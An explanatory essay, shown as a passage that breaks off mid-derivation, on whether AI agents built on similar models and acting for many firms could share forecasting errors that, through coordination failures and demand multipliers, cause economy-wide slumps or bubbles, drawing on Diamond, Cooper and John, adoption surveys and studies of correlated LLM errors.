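# Could similar AI agents acting for many firms cause economy-wide slumps and bubbles?

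## Coordination failure and the case that AI agents could cause it

In economics, a coordination failure is a bad outcome that a group of firms or people could escape together but that none of them can profitably escape by acting alone. Since the 1980s, economists have used the idea to explain how an economy can fall into a recession and stay there even though its workers, machines and customers' needs have not changed. Firms are now beginning to let AI systems set prices, plan hiring and choose investments, and many of those systems run on the same few underlying models. If the systems make the same mistake about the economy at the same time, many firms could cut back together, and each firm's cuts would then seem justified because the others had cut back too.

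### Two firms that hire or cut

Suppose two firms must each choose between hiring workers and cutting jobs, and neither knows what the other will do. Each firm's workers are customers of the other. Each firm earns 10 if both hire and 5 if both cut. If only one hires, it earns 2, because it pays more wages and finds few customers. The other firm earns 6, because it saves on wages and still sells to the hiring firm's workers.

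| Earnings (A, B) | B hires | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A hires | 10, 10 | 2, 6 |
| A cuts | 6, 2 | 5, 5 |

When both firms hire, neither wants to change, because switching to cutting would lower its payoff from 10 to 6. The same is true when both cut, because a firm that hired alone would fall from 5 to 2. Each outcome is an *equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no firm gains by changing its choice alone. The equilibrium in which both cut is a coordination failure, because both firms would prefer the one in which both hire, but neither can get there by itself.

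Which of the two outcomes the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let p be one firm's estimate of the probability that the other will hire. Hiring then earns 10p + 2(1 − p) on average, or 2 + 8p, and cutting earns 6p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + p. Hiring is at least as good as cutting when 2 + 8p ≥ 5 + p, or p ≥ 3/7 (about 43%). If both firms put the chance at 45%, they will hire and earn 20 in total, but if both put it at 40%, they will cut and earn 10 in total.

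The *fundamentals*, the real conditions a decision should respond to, such as costs, productivity and customers' underlying demand, are the same in every cell of the table, so they don't explain the difference between the two equilibria. *Aggregate demand*, the total spending on goods and services in the economy, does differ. It falls when both firms cut jobs, because the wages each firm stops paying had been spent on the other's products. A manager who predicted poor sales and cut jobs will then see poor sales and find no mistake in the forecast.

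### Where the theory comes from

The economist Peter Diamond gave the argument its best-known form. In *Aggregate Demand Management In Search Equilibrium*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1982, Diamond (1980) imagined an island whose people search the beaches for coconut palms. Taller trees take more effort to climb, and a taboo forbids people to eat nuts they have picked themselves, so a climber must find someone else with nuts to swap. The more islanders climb, the easier it is to find a partner, and the taller the trees that are worth climbing. The same island can therefore settle at a high level of activity or at a low one, where people climb only the shortest trees.

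The scientific background paper for the 2010 Nobel Prize in economics, which Diamond shared, treats this result as a reason for governments to manage aggregate demand and so steer the economy towards its best equilibrium. But Diamond warned against drawing policy conclusions directly from such a special model. Near the end of his own paper, he made a point that bears closely on AI agents, which is that nothing in the model ensures that people correctly forecast their chances of trading, individually or on average. He thought errors were especially likely while the economy was still moving between states.

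Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, compared several such models and found that they share two features. One player's action changes what the others earn, and it also changes what is best for them to do. The table shows both. When B hires instead of cutting, A earns 8 more if A hires and 1 more if A cuts. Hiring earns A 3 less than cutting if B cuts, but 4 more if B hires.

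Cooper and John also described where this argument does not apply. The failure requires imperfect competition or prices that adjust too little, because if every firm could sell as much as it liked at the going price, none would need to worry about other firms' payrolls. Within a single industry, the reaction is usually reversed, since a firm has reason to produce more when a rival produces less of the same good. The two firms in the table are therefore better thought of as a carmaker and a restaurant chain, for example, than as two carmakers.

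### Two neighbouring problems

A *demand externality* is an effect of one firm's decision on other firms' sales that the firm doesn't take into account. The hiring example contains one, but demand externalities can also do harm without a coordination problem. If a firm that cuts while the other hires earned 12 instead of the 6 in the table, each firm would earn more by cutting, whether the other hired (12 against 10) or cut (5 against 2). Both would therefore cut and earn 5, no matter how sure each was that the other would hire.

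In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model firms that can replace workers with AI. A firm that does so keeps all the savings in wages, but the worker's lost spending falls on every firm in the sector; with ten equal firms, each bears a tenth of it. Firms therefore automate too much even when all of them can see the fall in demand coming. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas distinguish this from a coordination failure, which communication could resolve, and conclude that only a tax on automation would correct it. In the original table, a believable promise to hire would be enough. The distinction matters for AI agents because a shared forecasting error can cause a coordination failure, whereas in the layoff model firms automate too much even with perfect forecasts.

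Colluding firms gain at their customers' expense by holding prices above the competitive level, while in a coordination failure the firms lose too. The US Justice Department made this kind of accusation of collusion when it sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. It alleged that the software used the landlords' private data and harmed competition among them. If that is right, the landlords profited from converging on similar rents and had no reason to want to stop.

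### What an AI agent is, and who has the last word

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that leading developers still disagree. OpenAI emphasizes that agents complete tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that they direct their own steps and choose their own tools. A loose definition is enough for questions about the whole economy, so here an AI agent means an AI system that makes or recommends decisions for a firm with some independence from the firm's staff. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text. The firm or its supplier gives the model instructions, data and access to other software.

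How far an agent's mistake spreads depends on what the staff still do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement. The developer chooses this level separately from how capable the agent is. The paper ranks agents by the role left to the user. Near the bottom of the scale, the agent gives *advice*. For example, a manager asks for a sales forecast, weighs it and places the order. Higher up, the user only approves certain steps, and Feng and colleagues worry that inattentive users will approve them without checking. This is close to *advice accepted by default*, where a recommendation takes effect unless somebody objects. At the top is *full delegation*, where the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control.

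Landlords were using the middle arrangement before LLM agents existed. RealPage's software had an "auto accept" function, and the complaint printed in the Federal Register (2025) describes how the property company Greystar set daily and weekly limits on it and chose the days on which it applied. Staff could still overrule the software. According to the complaint, one participant at a users' meeting in May 2021 said that the model was reacting too slowly for about a third of the properties they managed, and that they were setting rents above its recommendations. Such overrides can keep firms from all making the same error, but only if staff at each firm decide independently. The participants in that meeting came from competing landlords and were telling one another about their plans to raise rents.

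### From shared models to the wider economy

The fear that AI would lead many firms to make the same mistakes at once took shape in finance. Gensler and Bailey (2020), in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, argued that wide use of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, could make financial firms more alike and more interconnected, and that the resulting fragility could spread to the whole economy. Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance*, recounts that Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Bailey expected models built on the same datasets to produce "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep". They also had a precedent from before the 2008 crisis, when much of the financial sector relied on the same three credit-rating agencies.

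In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) extended the worry to firms in general. They wrote that if many firms use copies of the same agent, its errors may be more correlated than human errors are and "do not wash out in the aggregate". They offered this as a possibility for economists to study, and their one example was from automated trading, the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. More recent statements are similar. For instance, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that agents with overlapping training data may converge on similar strategies even if the firms never collaborate.

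### The argument in four premises

Joined to the older theory of slumps, this worry becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Many firms let AI agents decide, or accept their advice by default.
2. The agents' errors are correlated, so that when one firm's agent is too gloomy, the others tend to be too gloomy as well.
3. Firms' reactions to one another amplify a shared error.
4. Nothing offsets the error in time.

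Suppose the hiring example has a thousand firms that sell to one another, with the same payoffs, and p is the share of the other firms that hire. If agents at 300 firms wrongly predict a slump and cut jobs, p is about 70%, well above the threshold of 3/7. The rest do best to keep hiring, and the 300 would gain by reversing their cuts. If 600 firms cut jobs instead, p is only about 40%, which is below the threshold, so the remaining 400 should cut as well, even though their own agents made no error.

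How often the economy comes near that threshold depends on how correlated the agents' errors are. Suppose each of a thousand firms uses an agent that wrongly predicts a slump one time in ten. If the agents err independently, roughly 100 firms cut in any given period, which is far from the threshold. If the agents are identical, all thousand firms cut together in about one period in ten and hire in the rest.

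The firms with identical agents earn more on average, 9.5 each per period against about 8.9 with independent errors, because no firm ever hires while others cut. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a related reason for optimism, because agents that share training data and design may be unusually good at tasks that reward making the same choice. But the figure of 9.5 depends on all the firms resuming hiring as soon as the bad period ends. They may not, since cutting is also an equilibrium. If each slump lasts three periods instead of one, average earnings drop to 8.75, below the average with independent errors.

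The fourth premise includes the words "in time" because agents can act on a new forecast within minutes, while it takes longer for a central bank to lower interest rates, a government to spend more, or staff to overrule a forecast that looks wrong. Existing safeguards may also be unsuited to the problem. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the tools that financial regulators use to protect the system as a whole were designed around human failure and do not address failures that emerge when agents interact.

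The same four premises can produce a bubble, in which asset prices rise far above what fundamentals support, if the shared error is too optimistic rather than too pessimistic. The hiring example does not show this harm, because optimism there moves firms to the better equilibrium. Diamond likewise noted that overoptimistic islanders might climb just as many trees as they should. Optimism does harm only where fundamentals cannot sustain the activity it causes, as when firms build capacity for customers who will never come.

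## Whether the AI models firms rely on make the same mistakes

Two of the argument's four premises describe the present: many firms let AI agents make decisions, and the agents' errors are correlated. Experiments on AI models test fairly directly whether the errors are correlated. The evidence on how many firms delegate decisions is rougher, because most surveys only record whether a firm uses AI, and that can include firms whose staff just draft emails with a chatbot.

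### How many firms use AI to price, hire and invest

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey of non-farm employers of all sizes. About 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. By early May the national rate had reached 19.8%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Only about one in ten businesses answered the survey, but that still produced about 117,000 responses.

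Other surveys have found much higher rates of AI use. The American Action Forum think tank's *The Daily Dish* describes a survey of senior executives in four countries in which 78% of US businesses reported using AI, most often to generate text. In France, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI. The French figure is higher partly because it leaves out the smallest firms. Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function.

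The clearest recent figures on pricing are British. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) reports that 21% of firms in consumer-facing industries use algorithms to adjust prices to data on demand, capacity or competitors, and that firms expect this to reach 31% within a year. These algorithms include older software as well as AI, so the share using LLM agents is probably smaller. US firms seldom disclose whether they use AI to set prices, so Adams, Liu and Miller (2026) counted job advertisements instead in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*. *The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a longer study using the same method, found that the share of pricing jobs requiring AI skills had grown more than tenfold since 2010 but peaked at only 1.5%.

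The figures for hiring come mostly from companies that sell related products or services. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, the résumé-writing service MyPerfectResume surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers, of whom 73% said they use AI in hiring decisions and 52% said AI supports workforce planning. The 52% figure matters more for the economy as a whole, because workforce planning affects how many jobs there are, and other firms' sales depend on the total wage bill. Tools that rank applicants affect who gets those jobs.

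The use of AI for investment decisions is harder to measure because the closest category in the Census survey is strategy and business development. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 45% of the firms that use AI use it for that purpose, or about 8% of all firms. Financial firms might be further ahead, but in a 2025 speech, *AI and Central Banking*, Federal Reserve governor Barr described AI in finance as concentrated in tasks such as text analysis, information search and customer service. He said firms were still largely experimenting with AI for trading and credit decisions.

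### How often a person still decides

In the Census survey, 66% of firms that use AI said that it only helps their staff with tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI had done so for a small number of tasks.

The hiring surveys differ widely on how often AI rejects applicants with little or no human review. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 65% of managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a person sees them. In another survey of hiring managers, covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 6% said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Another 19% said that AI screens out some candidates under rules set by people, and 32% said that AI ranks candidates while people make every final decision. Perhaps many managers in the MyPerfectResume survey had simple filters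 in mind, such as a rule that rejects anyone without a required licence. If so, the 65% figure is weak evidence of how often an AI agent's own judgement decides the outcome.

Users seem to be handing more work over to AI. The European Central Bank study *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) draws on usage data from Anthropic's website Claude.ai. According to EconoTimes' summary, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), automation rose from 27% of task-oriented interactions in January 2025 to 39% in August. However, the site's users include private individuals, so this is weak evidence about firms.

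The premise that firms widely delegate decisions to AI is therefore mostly false today if it means full delegation. It is closer to true if it includes taking advice from AI, which can also spread a shared error. A manager who receives a pessimistic sales forecast from an AI model and has no better information has little reason to overrule it.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

Consumers and businesses buy from the same few AI companies, but in different proportions. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, collected figures on both for a simulation of AI financial advice. Among chatbots, which are mainly consumer products, one provider had 80.5% of worldwide usage in September 2026, according to StatCounter, which measures web traffic. Business spending on access to models was more evenly divided. Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, estimated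 that the top three suppliers had 40%, 27% and 21% of it in December 2025.

Economists often summarize such shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (H), the sum of their squares. H is the probability that two customers picked at random, weighted by use or spending, have the same supplier. It is 0.66 for chatbots and about 0.28 for business spending.

The business figure is the better guide to firms' agents, which usually reach a model through a paid connection. The consumer figure is more relevant to a shopkeeper who asks a public chatbot what to charge. Neither measures shares of pricing or hiring decisions, since the spending also pays for writing software and answering customers. The figures can overstate how much firms rely on the same model, because each supplier offers several. They can also understate it because, as Kohli points out, several consumer products run on the same underlying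 models, so two firms can buy from different companies and still depend on one model.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers", but it treats this as an operational risk. Unlike an outage at a large supplier, which would stop many firms' agents at once, a shared forecasting error could go unnoticed because the agents would keep running and each firm would see only its own forecast.

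### Similar answers and shared errors

Suppose a central bank raises interest rates, and the agents at a thousand retailers all lower their sales forecasts by 3%. If sales then fall by 3%, the forecasts were right. The firms should all order less stock, and doing so is a *correct common response to news*. If sales would have fallen by only 1% on fundamentals alone, every forecast was two percentage points too low. This is a *correlated error*, and averaging the forecasts does not reduce it. If half the forecasts had been two points too low and half two points too high, the average would have been right.

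Similar answers alone don't show which of these has happened. For example, Kohli cites a finding that two leading models' sentiment measures correlate at 0.78. Some of that agreement must come from both models reading the same news correctly. To measure correlated error, a researcher needs to know the right answer and subtract it from each model's answer.

Errors can be correlated for several reasons, most obviously because firms use the same model. Firms that put the same question to the same model get similar answers, mistakes included, apart from random variation and whatever each firm adds from its own data. Models from different companies can also share mistakes because their developers train them on overlapping text. If that text discusses bond market falls that preceded recessions but rarely mentions those that didn't, several models may overestimate how reliably such falls predict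 recessions.

Developers also train models towards similar goals, often by rewarding answers people prefer. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, suggest this may push capable models towards the same responses even when their designs differ, though they leave the mechanism to future research.

Some causes of shared mistakes lie outside the model, so changing model suppliers does not remove them. A wrong first estimate of national retail sales will mislead every agent that reads it. Firms that buy the same vendor's software share its settings and instructions, as RealPage's customers did.

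### What averaging can remove

Let N be the number of firms, and let each agent's forecast miss the truth by an error that is zero on average and has variance σ². The *error correlation* ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, so the covariance of each pair is ρσ². The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, which gives

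[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

As N grows, the term (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² does not change. This remainder is the *risk floor*, the part of the average error that adding agents cannot remove.

Suppose a thousand firms each use an agent to forecast sales, and each agent's errors have a standard deviation of 10%. If the errors are independent, their average across the firms has a standard deviation of 10%/√1,000, or about 0.3%. If every pair of agents' errors has a correlation of 0.5, that figure is about 7.1%, more than twenty times as large, even though each agent is just as accurate.

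The same formula gives the *effective number of decision-makers*, the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the correlated group's average. It is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], which approaches 1/ρ as N grows.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of the average error | Effective number of decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 9.9 |
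| 0.5 | 7.1% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |

Even a weak correlation between firms' errors removes most of the benefit of having many decision-makers. At a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice by comparing two firms, the errors of a thousand decision-makers cancel out only about as well as those of ten independent ones.

The formula assumes that errors average zero, so it leaves out permanent bias. If every agent's forecast is always 2% too high, the average forecast is also 2% too high, whatever ρ is. Language models may have such biases. Kohli reports a finding that their forecasts of stock returns extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts do.

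### A test with trading decisions

Ross and colleagues derived the same risk floor and then tried to measure it. They gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, price volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five responses per scenario and used a linear regression to find how much of its trading the price gap explained. They call the explained part *corrective*, because it pushes the price towards the true value, and the rest *non-corrective*. They then calculated the correlation between the non-corrective parts for each of the 21 pairs of models.

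The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, whether capability was measured by a knowledge and reasoning test or by users' ratings. Having the same provider made no significant difference. Averaging across models could not reduce the variance of the leftovers below about 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, so ρ in the formula was about 0.48.

But non-corrective actions can be well-reasoned responses to other features of a scenario, as Ross and colleagues themselves say. Suppose two models both buy less of an underpriced asset than usual because its price is swinging wildly. That may be sensible caution, but a regression on the price gap counts it as non-corrective in both models, which raises their correlation. This matters most for the result on capability, because better models may resemble one another more partly because they make the same good adjustments.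 In the simulated markets that Ross and colleagues ran next, adding LLM traders made prices more accurate as long as the traders' shared information was sound.

The sample is also small. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs aren't independent and the result is less certain than the usual significance test implies. The finding on providers is even less certain. The paper lists eight models across its experiments, two from each of four providers, and any seven of them include only three pairs from the same provider, so the experiment could easily miss a real effect.

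Finally, averaging five responses removes much of the random variation in a model's answers. A firm that acts on a single response gets all of that variation, so firms' agents would probably be somewhat less correlated than those in the test.

### Tests with known answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used exam questions to avoid the problem of separating errors from sensible behaviour. It compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and, in a second dataset, of 349 models to about 12,000. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first dataset, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second dataset, the figures were 42% and 13%.

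Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This supports Ross and colleagues' result on capability, using much more data and a better measure of error. The two papers differ on the effect of sharing a provider. In Kim and colleagues' larger group, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs did, after adjusting for other features, and in the smaller group about 2 points more. A shared provider does seem to matter, but most of the agreement remains without it. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

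Agreement can easily exceed the rate expected from random guessing, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people choose them too. The 60% agreement rate is also not a correlation of 0.6, because it leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong. Two models could give the same wrong answer to nearly every question they both miss and still make most of their mistakes on different questions.

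Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to a business decision. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs and compared a sample of the ratings with their own. The gaps between the models' ratings and the human ones were strongly correlated across models. They then simulated 20 firms filling the same job, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with fewer than 1% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, so all 20 firms may have been right to reject them. The simulation shows that the models make similar choices, but the comparison with human ratings is better evidence that they make similar mistakes, although it treats the researchers' own opinions of the résumés as correct.

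More recent tests measure something closer to the ρ in the formula. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 models to judge claims whose truth was known and recorded when each model accepted a false one. Based on classifiers that read the models' internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 if they came from the same family and 0.26 if they didn't. For the models' written answers, the correlation across all pairs was 0.25.

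If a thousand agents each have an error of 10%, their average error is about 6.0% when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and about 5.1% when it is 0.26. Using many model families instead of one would therefore reduce the average error slightly, but it would still be far above the 0.3% that independent agents would produce.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found somewhat more correlation in a panel of nine LLMs that labelled a thousand items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.18 independent models. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

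A majority vote among models doesn't correct mistakes that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98% of the questions, but voting doesn't show which one. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

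*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) provides less clear evidence. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some of their confident mistakes on hard science questions, but the overlap was not statistically significant, and the comparison rested on only 12 questions that both had got wrong.

Together, the tests that measure errors directly suggest a correlation of roughly 0.25 to 0.4 between models' errors, but the correlation may differ for agents working for firms. Every model in these tests was given the same question and information, whereas a firm's agent also has data on the firm's own orders, costs and customers, which should make its errors less like other agents'. The test questions also had answers that already existed, while a forecast of next year's sales depends on events that no training text contains. An unexpected shock could make every forecaster, human or AI, wrong in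 the same direction.

None of these tests compares AI agents with managers making the same business decisions. Managers' errors are correlated too, because they read the same newspapers, hire the same consultants and follow the same fashions. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.2, the thousand firms would start with an average error of 4.5% rather than 0.3%. Moving to agents with a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 7.1%, a much smaller change than a comparison with independent errors implies. The average error could even fall if the agents were accurate enough. With individual errors of 6% instead of 10%, it would be about 4.2%. The risk floor ρσ² depends on both the correlation and the size of individual errors, so the evidence that better models have more correlated errors doesn't show whether their greater accuracy makes up for it.

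### How many independent decision-makers remain

Kohli combined supplier concentration and model similarity into an estimate of the effective number. The estimate concerns millions of people who get investment advice from AI agents. In the model, a share h of the variation in agents' views comes from each client's own circumstances. Two agents that use the same provider share everything else. Two agents that use different providers share only the part that is common to all models, which has a correlation of ρₓ. Since two agents have the same provider with probability H, the average correlation between agents' views is

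ρ = (1 − h)[H + (1 − H)ρₓ].

With h = 0.4, ρₓ = 0.48 and the chatbot figure of H = 0.66, the correlation is about 0.49. The effective number is therefore 1/0.49, or 2.0. With the business figure of H = 0.28, the effective number is 2.7. Even if no two agents shared a provider, so that H was zero, it would rise only to 3.5, because the part common to all models would remain.

These numbers are uncertain. The chatbot shares come from measured web use, and the business shares come from an investor's estimate. The value of ρₓ comes from Ross and colleagues' trading test, which may not measure error. If ρₓ were 0.26, the correlation that Gorbett and colleagues found across families, the business figure would be 3.6 instead of 2.7.

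The value of h is an assumption, and it affects the results more than anything else does. In other simulations, Kohli varied it from 0.2 to 0.9. At business concentration, those values give effective numbers of 2.0 and 16. Ordinary firms may well fall towards the higher end of that range, since a bakery and a steelmaker have less in common than two people saving for retirement. Kohli also notes that there is not yet large-scale data on what such agents do in markets.

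The effective number also describes only the firms that follow an agent. Suppose some of the thousand firms follow agents with an error correlation of 0.5, while the rest make independent errors of the same size. If 180 firms follow the agents, in line with the Census Bureau's 18%, the average error across all thousand is about 1.3%. If 320 do, closer to the employment-weighted share, it is 2.3%. Excluding firms that use AI only to assist their staff would leave about 60, and the average error would be 0.5%, not much above the 0.3% with no AI at all. But those staff may still act on the AI's advice, so 60 is probably too low. The shared part of the error grows in proportion to the number of firms that follow the agents. If that number rose from 180 to 540, the average error would roughly triple, to 3.8%, even if the models did not change.

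## How firms' reactions to one another amplify a shared mistake

If the errors of a thousand firms' agents have a correlation of 0.5, the average error is about 7.1%. That figure assumes each firm acts on its own forecast and ignores the others. But firms respond to one another, because one firm's spending on wages and supplies is income for others. Their responses can shrink a shared mistake, enlarge it, or move the economy to a different equilibrium.

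### The multiplier

Suppose each firm decides by what percentage to raise or lower its orders. Let aᵢ be firm i's change, ā the average change across all firms, and sᵢ the firm's own impulse, meaning the change it would make if the others changed nothing. If each firm also responds to the average, then

aᵢ = sᵢ + rā.

Here r is the *complementarity strength*, which measures how far a firm changes its own action when the average action of all firms changes by one unit. Averaging the equation over all firms gives ā = s̄ + rā, where s̄ is the average impulse, and therefore

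ā = s̄/(1 − r).

The factor 1/(1 − r) is the *multiplier*. Suppose r is 0.5 and every agent's forecast is too pessimistic, so each firm mistakenly cuts its orders by 2%. The firms see average orders fall by 2% and cut by another 1%, which leads them to cut by a further 0.5%, and so on. The cuts add up to 4%, twice the original mistake.

A mistake that only one firm makes hardly spreads. If one firm in a thousand wrongly cuts by 2%, average orders fall by 0.002%, and the other firms' reactions double the drop to 0.004%. Subtracting the average from the first equation gives aᵢ − ā = sᵢ − s̄, which doesn't contain r. Reactions therefore enlarge only the part of the error that firms have in common.

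The table applies the multiplier to a thousand firms whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 10%.

| Complementarity strength (r) | Multiplier | Average error, independent agents | Average error, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3% | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.6% | 14.1% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.6% | 35.4% |

Strong reactions do little harm when firms' errors are independent, because the average error is almost zero and there is little to amplify. Strong reactions become dangerous when the errors are correlated.

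The formula also assumes that the reactions continue until they die out. With r at 0.5, the first three rounds account for seven-eighths of the total. If firms take months over each round, a central bank has time to respond before most of the damage occurs. Agents that adjust orders daily could complete all three rounds before the first appeared in official statistics.

### Reactions that reinforce and reactions that offset

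Economists call firms' decisions *strategic complements* when r is positive, meaning that one firm's cut gives others more reason to cut, and *strategic substitutes* when r is negative, meaning that it gives them more reason to expand. With r at −0.5, a mistaken 2% cut by every firm shrinks to about 1.3%.

In a whole economy, some of firms' reactions to one another amplify a mistake and others dampen it. When a carmaker lays off workers, restaurants lose customers, but rival carmakers gain customers and other firms can hire workers more cheaply. *Coordinating Business Cycles* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025) models an economy in which a firm that expands raises demand for other firms' products but also drives up the cost of the labour and capital they need. Whether firms' decisions reinforce one another overall depends on which effect is stronger. An error by the agents of a single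 industry might therefore partly correct itself, while the same error across many industries could grow.

Cooper and John proved that strategic complementarity is enough to produce a multiplier above one, but not enough to produce several equilibria. Their argument uses the *reaction function*, a curve that gives a firm's best action for each average action of the others. In an equilibrium where all firms act alike, a firm's best action equals the average. If a firm always responds less than one for one to changes in the average, there can be only one such equilibrium. For several equilibria, the response r must be at least 1 over some range.

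The curve can meet the condition three times if it is S-shaped, with weak reactions at both ends and strong ones in the middle. The lowest and highest equilibria are then stable, but the middle one is unstable because a small departure from it leads to a larger one. The hiring game described at the start is an extreme case. With a thousand firms, a firm's best choice switches from cutting to hiring when the share of other firms that hire passes 3/7, and the firm does not react to changes that leave the share on the same side of 3/7.

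The strength of firms' reactions also affects how long the damage lasts. If every firm responds to a change by the others with a change half as large (r = 0.5), a shared error does twice the harm it would do without those reactions, but the harm ends when the agents correct their forecasts. Where firms react more than one for one, a temporary error can push the economy past a threshold, and agents with correct forecasts would then advise their firms to stay there.

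Cooper and John also discuss a borderline case from the economist John Bryant, in which a group's output depends on the member who makes the least effort. Nobody gains by working harder than that member, so every common level of effort up to some maximum is an equilibrium. If a shared error lowered everyone's effort, effort would not tend to recover.

Their results also give a reason to worry more about shared pessimism than shared optimism. When each firm's activity benefits the others, firms do less than they would jointly choose to do, even in the best equilibrium. A small shared error towards optimism would therefore leave them all better off.

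### The big push

Spending can produce two equilibria only under certain conditions. *Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) works out those conditions using a model of a poor country that might industrialize. In each sector, small workshops turn one unit of labour into one unit of goods, and a single large firm can build a factory. Competition from the workshops holds the price at 1.

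Suppose each sector has 100 units of labour and workshops pay a wage of 1. Building a factory takes 20 units of labour, and the factory then makes two goods with each further unit. If the factory also pays a wage of 1, a firm that builds alone sells 100 goods, uses 70 units of labour and earns 30, so it builds regardless of what the others do. If building took 60 units instead, the firm would lose 10, which would reduce total income and make building even less attractive to the next firm. Each case has only one equilibrium, even though every firm's profits add to demand for the others' goods.

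Now suppose factories must pay 1.5 to attract workers, and building again takes 20 units of labour. A firm that builds alone pays 105 in wages, sells 100 goods and loses 5. But if every sector builds a factory, each has 80 units of labour left to make 160 goods, pays 150 in wages and makes a profit of 10. It is therefore an equilibrium for no firm to build, and also for every firm to build. A lone factory loses 5 but pays its workers 35 more than they would earn in workshops, so total income rises by 30 and other firms sell more.

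The crucial condition is that a firm's move helps other firms even when the firm itself loses by it. The hiring game meets this condition because a firm that hires alone loses 3 but adds 1 to the other firm's earnings.

Murphy and colleagues found that the timing of investment can have a similar effect, because a firm that builds capacity now raises incomes later, when other firms that invested will be selling their products. They quote Sawyer's account of nineteenth-century American entrepreneurs, whose "parallel errors of over-estimation" helped to create the growth they expected. Their own model produces the same result with rational entrepreneurs, provided that interest rates don't rise too much. AI agents that shared an overly optimistic or pessimistic forecast could likewise make it come true.

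### A shared forecast as a public signal

Firms often have to act before they can see what others are doing. A *public signal*, meaning information that every firm sees and knows the others see, gives them evidence about both fundamentals and what other firms will do.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, calculated how much weight such a signal receives. Each decision-maker in their model wants to match the fundamentals, θ, and also to stay close to the average action:

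aᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ(θ) + rEᵢ(ā),

where Eᵢ is firm i's expectation. Each firm sees a public signal with precision α and a private signal with precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the signal's error. A firm that cared only about fundamentals would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, firms instead give it

α/[α + β(1 − r)],

which is larger whenever r is between 0 and 1.

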